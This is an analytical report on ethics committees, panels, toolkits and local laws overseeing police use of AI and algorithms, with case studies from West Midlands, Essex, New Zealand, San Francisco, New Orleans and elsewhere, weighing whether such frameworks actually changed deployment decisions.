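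Marion Oswald, a law professor who has chaired the committee from the start, describes its limits in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022). She explains that the committee relies on the police to tell it how a tool will affect people, and that it cannot start an investigation. It reviewed 18 projects in its first 18 months but had not yet been able to monitor any tool in live use.

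### The 2024 study

Oswald and colleagues studied the committee's influence for six months. They interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives who had no part in the committee's work. They also reviewed the committee's published minutes and papers, and watched demonstrations of the lab's monthly crime forecast and a test version of its offender management tool.

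Oswald chaired the committee and led the study, and a second researcher was also a member, so both were helping to judge their own committee. To reduce the conflict, researchers with no link to the committee chose the interviewees from the committee and the lab, and analysed their interviews. The separation was incomplete, because one of the two members helped with some recruitment and data collection and took part in sessions to refine the themes, and one did much of the writing. Most of the committee and police interviewees were also describing their own work, which gave them reasons to be generous. The most reliable findings are therefore those that the published papers confirm, and those that reflect badly on the committee.

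### The Most Serious Violence model

The committee's firmest advice concerned a model from the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project that West Midlands Police led for several forces. The model would score people already known to the police for their risk of committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), it drew on four forces' records, including how often somebody had been a victim of crime and how closely they were connected to people charged with serious violence. The team described the model as "nearly ready for operationalisation".

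A police representative told Oswald and colleagues that the team had offered the committee "a fifty four percent prediction" that a named person would commit such an offence within two years. Taken at face value, this means 46 of every 100 people the model identified would not do so. Committee members repeatedly replied that 54% was not good enough.

The real figure was much lower, because the code contained an error. By March 2020 the committee knew that the error had made the model unviable, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020). The committee asked the team to come back with a plan and to consider whether police data could support this kind of prediction at all.

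In July the team presented a different design. It would focus on the 100 people with the highest scores and help officers prioritize among people they had already identified. Officers could not act on a score alone. The committee advised rejecting the design. The team had not explained how the model would improve on existing decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how police would avoid unjust and coercive treatment of young people. Members had raised these concerns before, and one complained that the project seemed to be going ahead no matter what they said.

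The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's advice, according to the police representative. The order of events affects how much credit the committee deserves. Oswald and colleagues write that the committee raised its concerns about accuracy before the coding error came to light, but members had known about the error for about three months when they voted for rejection. The team found the error itself, and the committee could hardly have found it from a briefing paper. The committee did refuse to accept a redesign that still left open what police would do to a teenager with a high score.

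In November 2021 the same national project presented a tool for analysing violent crime that used current information and made no predictions about individuals, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022). The Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) add that the presenter explained how the team had dealt with the committee's earlier comments on the tool. The committee may have encouraged the move away from prediction, but the team described the two projects as entirely separate, and it had good reason to try something simpler anyway because its first model had failed.

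### The offender management model

The lab's offender management tool has two parts. One calculates a harm score from how recent, frequent and serious a person's offences are, along with information such as drug misuse. The other predicts whether an offender will move on to high-harm crime within two years.

Members objected to the use of stop-and-search records in which officers had found nothing. Such a record shows only an officer's suspicion, and officers search some ethnic groups much more than others. The lab removed these records, and a police representative said that taking data out had not made the model less accurate. This is the most convincing example of the committee's influence, because the police themselves credit the committee and the lab's papers confirm the removal.

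The committee also asked whether the remaining data could reveal a person's ethnicity indirectly. The lab ran a statistical test and reported that it could not. The question was useful, but the lab would also need to compare error rates between groups.

The committee seems to have missed a different problem. For September 2021 to April 2022 the lab reported an accuracy of 92%, which sounds excellent. It also reported that the model found 75% of the people who moved on to high-harm crime, correctly cleared 93% of those who didn't, and was right about only 38% of the people it flagged. For every 1,000 offenders, those figures imply roughly the following:

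| | Moved on to high-harm crime | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 41 | 66 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 |

A model that flagged nobody would have been right about 946 people out of 1,000, an accuracy of almost 95%, so the headline accuracy figure was close to meaningless. Most of the people flagged were false alarms. Oswald and colleagues found no record that the committee commented on the decline in the share of correct flags. They suggest that a model with these results might be suitable only for identifying people unlikely to turn to high-harm crime. The harm was probably limited, since an internal evaluation found that offender managers made little use of the predictions. Early results from a rebuilt version were much better.

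### The dispute over suspect data

The hardest argument was about people whom police had named as suspects but never charged. A committee member told the researchers that the committee's advice had kept these people's records out of the tool. But the papers suggest that the lab had left the records out from the start, so the committee may only have supported an existing choice.

After evaluating the tool in 2022, the lab wanted to add suspect data. It brought the proposal back in June 2024 with case studies in which the data would have raised an offender's harm score sooner, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024). The lab argued that this mattered particularly in domestic abuse cases, where a victim may withdraw support for a prosecution. A man reported by three partners could be dangerous even if police have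 never charged him. The lab also said the new data would increase the number of people considered but reduce the number with the highest scores.

Members worried about the presumption of innocence, the number of people who might be flagged, and whether the tool could flag somebody based only on an unproven accusation. One member asked how often suspect data would have identified a person significantly earlier. The lab said this was hard to answer because examining each case took so much work.

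That was the right question, but analysts cannot answer it with case studies. They can always find a few offenders whom extra data would have exposed sooner, but those cases do not show how many innocent people the same data would have flagged. The lab could take a random sample of a few hundred past suspects, work out who would have crossed the threshold, and count how many later committed serious offences. The two sides were still discussing the proposal when the study came out in September 2024, and the committee did not mention the outcome in its next annual report.

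### Evidence of weak influence

One committee member told Oswald and colleagues that the lab sometimes made revisions that "don't necessarily address the problems". In March 2020, for example, the committee recommended an advisory group for the modern slavery project, made up of charities and other experts who could help shape the model. By July the team was planning to brief anti-slavery networks about the model and ask for feedback. A member objected that a briefing was not in the spirit of the advice, and the committee had to ask again for proper involvement.

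Police sometimes refused the committee's requests outright. For example, the committee asked police to commit to not sharing the model's results with immigration authorities, and the team replied that it could not guarantee this. It argued that the possibility of immigration enforcement against one victim was not a reason to leave other victims unidentified. Many people would disagree, but they can read the exchange because the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner published it.

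The same exchange shows why a committee needs members who understand statistics. The team said that the model found 60.6% of modern slavery cases and missed 17.02%. A model that finds 60.6% of cases misses 39.4%, so the second figure must be a share of something else, perhaps of all the cases reviewed. The committee recommended stating such results as counts, which anyone can check for consistency: how many people the model would flag, how many of those flags would be wrong, and how many real cases it would miss.

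Members often did not know what officers would do with a tool. In July 2020 they asked for every paper to explain this, but a year later they were still saying they could not judge a model's ethics without that information. This was partly because data scientists present the projects, while operational officers decide how to use them. One member also believed that the committee never checked what happened after it approved a project.

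One exception involved a tool for predicting violent crime hotspots. After committee members worried that senior officers might not understand its limitations, the chief superintendent responsible received a briefing and the force sent its teams new guidance, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024).

Oswald and colleagues also found few explicit references to human rights. In the minutes of 19 meetings, the word "privacy" appeared ten times, and the committee's comments mentioned the right to a fair trial only once. Counting words is a crude test, because members can raise an issue without naming the right involved. For instance, when they asked whether a knife crime forecast would help to justify searches without suspicion, they were asking about liberty. But if the minutes do not name the right, the lab may not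 realise that it has to protect it.

The biggest gap is that the force publishes no systematic record of whether it followed each piece of advice. The committee has a project tracker, but interviewees thought it inadequate. One member hoped the committee was making a real difference but admitted to not being able to see it. Another cited the projects that had stopped as proof of influence, but this is weak evidence without reasons for each decision, because the lab also drops projects on its own initiative, as it did with the project on community tensions.

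Some police thought the committee had too much influence. One representative complained that finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, which they didn't need. Another objected that members had questioned whether police should use drones at all, after the chief constable had already decided to. The police have a point about who makes the decision, and a committee that can delay a tool without being responsible for the delay is not very accountable. But members can hardly assess the harm of a drone project without asking what the drone is for. The force can solve the problem by giving a named officer a deadline to accept or reject the committee's advice.

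Most of the community representatives had never heard of the committee or were unsure what it did. One said they would be surprised if anyone interviewed had read the minutes. Publication helps researchers and journalists, but the people most likely to be scored or searched may need someone to talk to them in person. In June 2024 the committee agreed to start by attending existing community meetings.

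### The committee since 2024

The committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its recent work includes several tools that deal directly with the public or with evidence, according to the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*.

The most visible project is Andi-Esra, a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. Panel members were concerned that callers might think they were speaking to a person, so the force now tells callers they are not. Members also asked what would happen to callers who had trouble with the language or who needed the emergency number instead. The force changed the design to let callers bypass the chatbot and reach a human.

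The panel suggested that software that searches video evidence for objects should be used only for serious crimes, and it says its concerns contributed to the policy. It asked the lab to resubmit a model that predicts serious harm in stalking cases because the model risked producing many false alarms and missing many cases. It supported uploading indecent images to a national database but persuaded the presenter to take a gentler approach to children who had pictures of themselves or their partners.

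Oswald and colleagues had recommended an annual report, so this publication is an improvement. However, the panel wrote the account of its own success and describes no advice that the force rejected. The panel credits the chatbot with helping to make the force one of the best in the country at answering calls, but gives no figures on how many callers gave up or had to ring again. A panel that reviews projects also does not cover everything staff do with AI, as the Copilot error over the Maccabi match showed.

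### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, body-worn cameras and the Draft One report software, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In June 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups. Axon agreed not to sell it at that time. This was a bigger result than any in the West Midlands, because a dominant supplier's decision affects thousands of police departments.

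The relationship broke down in 2022. The board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned in protest. Axon then paused the project, apparently because of the public opposition, after the board's vote had failed to stop it.

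Axon later created a different advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Axon's 2019 decision had ruled out face recognition only until the technology improved, and it set no agreed standard of accuracy or fairness for the cameras to meet. The company can therefore argue that it kept its word, and it described the test as research. Most of the experts who had given the advice were no longer there to judge whether the technology had improved enough.

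### What made advice effective

Most of the advice that the police or the company followed required them to give up little. The lab could remove fruitless searches without making its model less accurate, and telling callers that they are speaking to a chatbot takes one sentence. The Most Serious Violence model did not work, and in 2019 face recognition on body cameras did not work well enough. Oswald and colleagues describe no case in which the committee persuaded West Midlands Police to give up a tool that worked and that officers wanted. The dispute over suspect data is a better test of the committee's power, because the lab believes that the data improves the tool.

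Specific requests also did better than general ones. A data scientist knows how to act on "Remove searches that found nothing", and anyone can check whether it has been done, whereas a team told to "Involve your partners more thoroughly" can hold one briefing and treat the request as met. The lab's staff complained that the committee sometimes chose an option from its list without explaining why, and Oswald and colleagues suggest inviting the staff back at the end of each meeting to hear the reasons.

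It also helped that the committee kept the same members. The national team had to face them three times over Most Serious Violence, and they remembered which questions it had failed to answer. Police officers often change jobs after about two years, so the committee has to keep explaining itself to new people. It also depends on the chief constable's support. Craig Guildford, who backed the 2024 study, left the post in January 2026, and his successors are free to take less notice of the committee.

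The force could make the committee's advice harder to ignore without giving it a veto. For each recommendation, the force would publish whether it accepted the advice, who decided, why, and when the project must return to the committee. Police answered the committee's comments on several projects point by point in 2020, so this is practicable. A project should also return early if the lab adds a new kind of data or if the share of correct flags falls below an agreed level. Under this rule, the offender management model would have returned because of its false alarms, whether or not a member had noticed them.

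### Cambridgeshire's new panel

In November 2026, Cambridgeshire announced that independent experts would scrutinise police use of AI, amid concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust (Elworthy, 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*).

Before the panel was in place, the force had started using two tools that the panel might have wanted to review. Elworthy (2026) reported in September, in *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, that the force had scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough in its first use of facial recognition. That month the force also began a pilot that lets residents report some non-emergency crimes in a conversation with AI (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*).

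One advantage of late scrutiny is that the panel can ask for results instead of predictions. It could start by asking how many of the 56,000 scans produced an alert, how many of those alerts were wrong, and what officers did to the people concerned. For the reporting pilot, it could ask how many residents abandoned the conversation and whether the AI ever failed to recognise an emergency. The force would then have to decide whether to continue, with both the panel's advice and the figures available.

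## Evidence on whether frameworks change deployment decisions

A deployment decision counts as evidence of a framework's effect if the agency would otherwise have decided differently and somebody can trace the difference to the framework. For example, if police in Cambridgeshire drop one of their new tools next year, the new panel may get the credit, but it will deserve it only if the force would otherwise have kept the tool.

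A police force changes its deployment decision if it rejects a tool, narrows a watchlist or postpones a launch. The change should also last. British police chiefs raised the match threshold, then lowered it again a month later. A study that ended before the reversal would have counted the increase as a success.

Nobody can observe what a police force would have done without an ethics framework, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. Dates are especially useful because a panel cannot have caused a decision that the force made before the panel met. Notes from the time are more reliable than interviews years later, when people may prefer to remember a decision as principled rather than forced by a shortage of money.

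Researchers also have to consider cost, poor accuracy, lawsuits and politics, which sometimes combine with a framework to influence a decision. For example, a team may reject a tool for poor accuracy, but it might never have found the problem if a workbook hadn't required it to test the tool.

### Why good evidence is scarce

Police forces rarely announce that they have rejected a tool. A rejected tool leaves no contract for journalists to find and no wrongful arrests to prompt lawsuits, so the public record probably understates how often frameworks prevent deployment. Even West Midlands Police keep no systematic public record of whether they followed their ethics committee's advice.

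Fair comparisons are also hard to find, because forces that volunteer to adopt a framework are probably more cautious to begin with. Suppose ten forces adopt a framework and reject four of every ten tools they consider, while ten other forces reject one in ten. The framework would not explain that difference if the first group already rejected four in ten before adopting it.

A trial could solve this problem by choosing at random which police forces use the framework, but England and Wales have only 43 forces. Suppose 40 of them are considering the same product, and 20 chosen at random have to complete the INTERPOL-UNICRI workbook first. If 9 of those 20 buy the product, compared with 14 of the other 20, the workbook appears to have cut purchases by 25 percentage points. With so few forces, though, the plausible range for the effect runs from a cut of about 55 points to an increase of about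 5.

A cheaper method would need only one police force. Before each assessment, the manager would write down the decision they expect to make and give it to an outside body. After the assessment, the outside body would compare the expected decision with the actual one and ask the manager about any difference. The manager might have changed their mind without the assessment, but a few dozen such comparisons would be better evidence than anything now available on the workbook.

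### Use of the INTERPOL-UNICRI toolkit

INTERPOL and UNICRI first released their toolkit in 2023. Northeastern Global News, the news service of Northeastern University, reports that law enforcement agencies around the world now use it. The toolkit is largely based on the work of Cansu Canca, a director at the university. The report is about use of the toolkit, which is much easier to show than a changed decision.

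| What somebody might count | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | People obtained the documents | Whether they read them |
| Officers trained | People attended a course | Whether they act differently afterwards |
| Readiness assessments | How an agency rates itself | Whether a low rating stops a purchase |
| Completed workbooks | A team answered the questions about a project | Whether the answers affected the decision |
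| Changed decisions | An agency did something different | Whether the toolkit was the reason |

The EU is funding a follow-up project, AI-POL, which works with law enforcement agencies in five countries. Its activities include workshops and a course for senior officers, assessments of each agency's readiness, and two pilots on public trust and transparency, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-POL*. The project will also produce two guidance documents, one on generative AI and one on AI in counter-terrorism, according to UNICRI's *AI-POL*. These may help with the shortage of practical instructions because they cover particular uses.

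The project's planned results are mostly about knowledge. Under the plan, leaders will be able to make informed decisions, agencies will learn about their weaknesses, and two of the agencies will better understand how to engage the public and "dispel common myths and misconceptions". None of the results requires an agency to change or refuse a tool. The pilots could even succeed by making people trust a tool they were right to distrust.

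In an October 2025 interview with Report.az, UNICRI's representative said the toolkit's greatest value lay in its introductory material, which explains AI and human rights in terms that police can understand. The first course for police leaders, which he described as "AI 101", was due to start the following month.

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether the toolkit has changed any agency's deployment decisions. It may have done so, since an agency could have quietly dropped a tool after completing the workbook, but nobody can yet cite the toolkit as proof that such frameworks work. To help find out, the EU could ask the five agencies to list every tool they considered during the project, what they decided about each one and why.

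### The Minderoo Centre's audit

A few studies have compared several deployments or agencies. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), written by University of Cambridge researchers for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, sets out minimum ethical and legal standards for police facial recognition and applies them to three British deployments. Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition* names the author as Evani Radiya-Dixit and lists the deployments as South Wales Police's trial from 2017 to 2019, the Metropolitan Police's live trial from 2016 to 2019, and South Wales Police's trial of facial recognition on mobile phones in 2021 and 2022.

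All three failed. Radiya-Dixit also found that people harmed by the technology lacked robust ways to obtain redress, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's press release. The *Bridges* ruling against South Wales Police supports part of the result.

The audit shows that police practice fell short of standards the researchers considered essential. It wasn't designed to measure a framework's effects, and two of the trials had ended three years before the standards came out. The researchers also chose the standards themselves, so a force might fail for omitting something the law doesn't require.

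The centre also published its *Audit Scorecard* (2022) so that outsiders could repeat the exercise. In it, the centre acknowledges that police use of facial recognition had improved. Applying the scorecard to the same forces every two years would show which practices had improved and when. Researchers could then check whether the changes followed a court ruling, new guidance or bad publicity.

### American surveillance ordinances

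Some American cities offer more evidence because they have turned a framework into local law. Their surveillance ordinances require an agency to submit a plan for each technology to elected officials, who can approve or reject it, and then to report regularly on its use. The campaign group Restore the Fourth describes this basic structure in *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*. The laws cover number plate readers, drones and many other devices as well as AI.

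Local governments rarely refuse surveillance technology outright. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet written to persuade Portland, Oregon, to pass a surveillance ordinance, covers seven Californian cities and counties. By January 2022 they had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered an agency to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara County had policies for more than 130 types of technology and the other six places had about ten each, so there was one rejection for roughly 190 policies. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley had also banned city use of facial recognition, but not in response to a proposal.

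Supporters say the process has its effect before the council votes. According to the fact sheet, residents and experts comment on a draft policy, and the agency usually makes several amendments before the vote. A manager in Oakland's transport department says the process made staff and suppliers deal with matters they might have overlooked. Agencies may also avoid proposing tools they expect a council to reject. Both effects are plausible, but a council that approves everything would produce the same voting record. A researcher could tell the difference by comparing first drafts with final policies and counting the changes that limit what police may collect, keep or share.

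Davis's police chief described a more limited purpose, saying that the council had approved most of what his department asked for and that the real goal was to disclose what the department had. Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report* summarises a review of at least 15 ordinances that found significant improvements in transparency and accountability where they had succeeded. The reviewers thought it too early to judge many of the others, and found minimal compliance by the New York Police Department. Lawfare published a favourable assessment of local surveillance laws, but its author wanted cities to do more about suppliers that use nondisclosure agreements to avoid scrutiny.

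More recent evidence from San Francisco is less encouraging. The city's surveillance technology ordinance took effect in 2019 and gave departments until that December to submit policies for the technology they already had. Auditors found that 31 of those technologies, 22 of them belonging to the police, still had no approved policy (*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025). The city had approved 53 policies by August 2024.

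Evasion is one possible reason for the backlog, but the committee that manages the process blamed the number of policies, the need for legal review and a staff shortage. The ordinance also requires the same approval process for every technology, however little it affects privacy. The auditors prefer the approach in San Jose, where only high-risk uses need the council's approval. That would leave more time to review tools such as face searches, although police might then describe a risky tool as a safe one.

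San Francisco's voters weakened the ordinance in March 2024. Police can now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval, and can keep using it while they wait. By then officers may depend on the tool, which would make it harder for the city's supervisors to refuse.

San Diego has also loosened its law, which the council passed unanimously in August 2022. The law originally gave agencies a year to get approval for their existing equipment. The council later gave them three more years, according to StateScoop, and exempted some security cameras, a police database and staff on federal task forces from review, according to Courthouse News. In December 2025, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the council voted 5–3 to keep using all 54 technologies under review, Tamrat reports. The law gave opponents a hearing and put each member's vote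 on record, but it didn't end the use of any of the technologies that day.

Oakland's ordinance has stricter wording. The council may approve a technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes how this process can fail. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested, and the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue those documents. Still, the ordinance gave the plaintiffs specific requirements to enforce, while an advisory body without such requirements can usually only complain when police ignore its requests.

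### New Zealand's refusal of live facial recognition

New Zealand Police do not use live facial recognition, and at first sight an ethical review seems to be the reason. Victoria University of Wellington's *Expert review puts spotlight on police use of facial recognition technology* (2021) lists ten recommendations that independent experts gave the force in December 2021. The first was to "continue to pause" any consideration of live use. In response, police promised to consult communities before deciding whether to use it, according to Biometric Update's *No live facial recognition for New Zealand police in self regulation pledge*.

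The word "continue" means that police had already paused before the experts reported. The force had also been embarrassed by its 2020 trial of Clearview AI's software, which RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* calls misguided. A refusal changed little in practice, because the force had no live system to switch off and no officers who relied on one.

The review probably had more influence on the policy that followed. Among other things, it recommended developing a policy statement on facial recognition surveillance in public places. In August 2024, New Zealand Police's *Police use of facial recognition technology* turned the pause into written policy. It accepts that live use has helped police elsewhere but concludes that in New Zealand the overall risks outweigh the benefits. Officers may search only after a "significant delay" between the recording and the analysis. The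 policy is stricter on live use than the EU's AI Act, but RNZ points out that the police audit themselves.

New Zealand Police republished the policy in October 2025 as *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. The New Zealand Police Association's *Live facial recognition* reports that the force still does not use live facial recognition, although Parliament is considering a law on police powers to collect images. It also reports that police in Western Australia have begun a live trial, which shows that a neighbouring force with similar technology available could choose differently. If the trial produces many arrests, New Zealand's policy will face its first serious test, because people will be able to see what the force may be giving up by not using the technology.

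### Essex Police's pause

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight, and stopped a year later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A false alert in Southend leads officers to approach the wrong person |
| February 2025 | University of Cambridge researchers test the software for bias |
| May 2025 | Computer Weekly reports criticism of the force's equality assessment; the National Physical Laboratory runs its own test |
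| 18–26 August 2025 | Three more false alerts; the force pauses deployments on the 26th |
| November 2025 | The ICO audits the force, and the county's data ethics committee discusses the bias results |
| March 2026 | The ICO reveals the pause, and both test reports come out |
| April 2026 | The force resumes deployments |

In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth describe how the Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. The software correctly identified about half of the people on the watchlist. It identified Black people on the list significantly more often than other groups, by about 10 in every 100 compared with white people. False alerts were rare, but four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, compared with a quarter of the actors.

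Essex Police has given two explanations for the pause. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), written for the public, says the force stopped after receiving the Cambridge study, while it investigated and waited for the second test. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) says the force paused after the three false alerts in August, but later also lists the pause among the force's responses to the Cambridge study. Jennings authorises the deployments, so he was assessing a system he was responsible for.

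Both explanations may be true. After the single false alert in October 2024, the force had the software changed to reject poor images and kept using it. In August 2025 it had three false alerts in nine days, one from a tiny image the software should have rejected. The date the force received the Cambridge results would show whether concern about bias could have influenced the decision on 26 August or only prolonged the pause.

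The ICO's audit is easier to rule out as a cause of the pause because it took place in November, after deployments had stopped, although Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to it. The data ethics committee also discussed the bias results only after the pause. Campaigners are a more plausible influence. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that in May 2025 experts criticised the force's earlier equality assessment for relying on tests of other companies' algorithms. This may have made the force more careful, but the Cambridge researchers had already run their test by then.

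Essex's pause in using a tool that officers valued is the clearest documented example here of a framework contributing to such a decision, and the strongest evidence for that contribution is legal. After *Bridges*, a lawsuit against another force, police could no longer safely rely on a supplier's assurance that software was fair. National police guidance passed this duty on to other forces. Essex says that the guidance and case law shaped its decision to commission tests. One of these, which it might not otherwise have commissioned, found a problem.

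It is much less clear that the framework changed how the force now uses the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory also found that the software recognised Black men most often and white men least often, but the difference was not statistically significant at the force's threshold of 55. Essex's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record a request for clearer public explanations. In December the committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two research teams together to explain why they disagreed.

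The force says it relied on both studies. However, it kept the threshold at 55 and declared that setting equitable, as the laboratory had concluded. The Cambridge researchers had thought the force could safely lower the threshold. The police's chief scientific adviser recommended keeping it between 50 and 55. He said that lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people on the watchlist but might not be worth the extra false alarms.

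The force did change other settings. The software now requires a face in the crowd to be at least 60 pixels across, up from 50, and rejects watchlist pictures with faces smaller than 100 pixels. These changes deal with false alerts caused by poor images. The force relies mainly on Corsight, the supplier, to address the racial gap in correct matches. Corsight says it has reduced the gap, but it apparently made that change after both tests, so somebody independent should test the software again.

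Essex also checked its past alerts and arrests and found no disparity between groups. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal the bias that Cambridge found, because the force has no record of the wanted people its cameras missed. Only another controlled test, with people whose identities the testers know, could measure that bias.

Between April and late July 2026 the force scanned about 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests with no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement reported by Biometric Update. The software produced 173 alerts, and officers acted on 143. If operators rejected some of the other 30 because the faces didn't match, "no false matches" would mean only that officers didn't stop the wrong person, which would still be a good result for passersby.

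### Tools withdrawn in Durham and Los Angeles

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used a model called HART to sort people in custody by their risk of reoffending within two years. Those rated medium risk could qualify for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. The force's use of HART received unusually close ethical scrutiny for its time. Marion Oswald and others drew on HART when they developed a checklist for police algorithms, and critics attacked the model's use of postcodes.

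The force stopped using HART in 2020 and said that constantly refining and refreshing the model took too many resources. A good ethical framework requires work of this kind, including checking a model for bias and updating it as crime changes. If that work took more resources than the force could spare, the framework contributed to the withdrawal without anyone deciding that the model was unethical. To find out, a researcher would need to know how much of the resources went to ethical and legal checks, and how much to ordinary maintenance.

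LASER was one of two predictive programmes that Los Angeles withdrew for different reasons. It gave people points for things such as gang membership, past violence and encounters with officers, and produced lists of "chronic offenders" for patrols to watch. In March 2019 the police department's inspector general found that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently, and the department ended the programme the next month. Activists had already campaigned against it and sued for its records. The inspector general's review probably influenced the timing, but public pressure had helped bring about the review.

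The department kept its other programme, PredPol, which forecast where property crime would occur, until April 2020. The police chief cited the cost during the pandemic as the reason for dropping it. The same activists had opposed both programmes, and the inspector general had been unable to establish that PredPol reduced crime. The chief may have found it easier to blame the budget than to admit that the critics were right, but a department short of money would also have had good reason to cut a programme with no proven benefit.

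Outside pressure was important in other withdrawals too. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, includes Pittsburgh, where student activists criticised a predictive policing experiment that involved Carnegie Mellon University. The city council then banned predictive policing and facial recognition. In São Paulo, a judge ruled against a proposed facial recognition system for the metro after a public defender and civil rights groups sued. Researchers learned of these cases because people protested or went to court, so the cases can't show how often an agency's own review quietly stops a project.

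### Live alerts in New Orleans

In New Orleans, officers used live facial recognition for at least two years despite a written rule restricting it. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the city had once banned facial recognition, although police had used it for years anyway. A 2022 ordinance then allowed it only for searches in specific violent crime cases, according to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025).

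The live alerts came from Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer. It has more than 200 facial recognition cameras, and an app alerted officers by phone when a camera found a possible match, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025). A framework that takes effect when an agency buys a tool could easily miss this arrangement, because a private group owned the cameras and chose the software.

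Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the ordinance, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. The *Washington Post* was asking about the programme at the time. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the suspension first covered only the district that includes the French Quarter and was extended to the whole city a few weeks later.

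Stopping the alerts seems to have required both the ordinance and the journalists. The alerts continued for two years despite the ordinance, perhaps because nobody checked what reached officers' phones. But without the ordinance, journalists would have had no specific rule to ask about, and Kirkpatrick would have had less reason to stop a tool she supported. Neither cost nor poor accuracy explains the suspension, since she told the council that everybody had seen the benefit of immediate alerts.

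The suspension may not have been complete. Police used Project NOLA's cameras to search for ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May 2025. A manhunt for named fugitives is one of the strongest cases for live facial recognition, but an exception made by police is different from one written into the ordinance. The ACLU, citing emails an activist obtained, said officers still appeared to be using the live system.

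Kirkpatrick asked the council to change the law. Members postponed the discussion several times, and in August 2025 Oliver Thomas, the council member behind the proposal, withdrew it. Thomas was running for mayor, and his campaign said the plan needed more study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement. Local politics therefore kept the 2022 limits in place, at least for the time being. In December, Michigan Public (2025) reported a continuing dispute over Project NOLA's work with the police. The ACLU of Louisiana argued that the live alerts had violated the ordinance. The council could find out whether the alerts really stopped by requiring a monthly count of those sent to officers' phones and checking it against Project NOLA's records.
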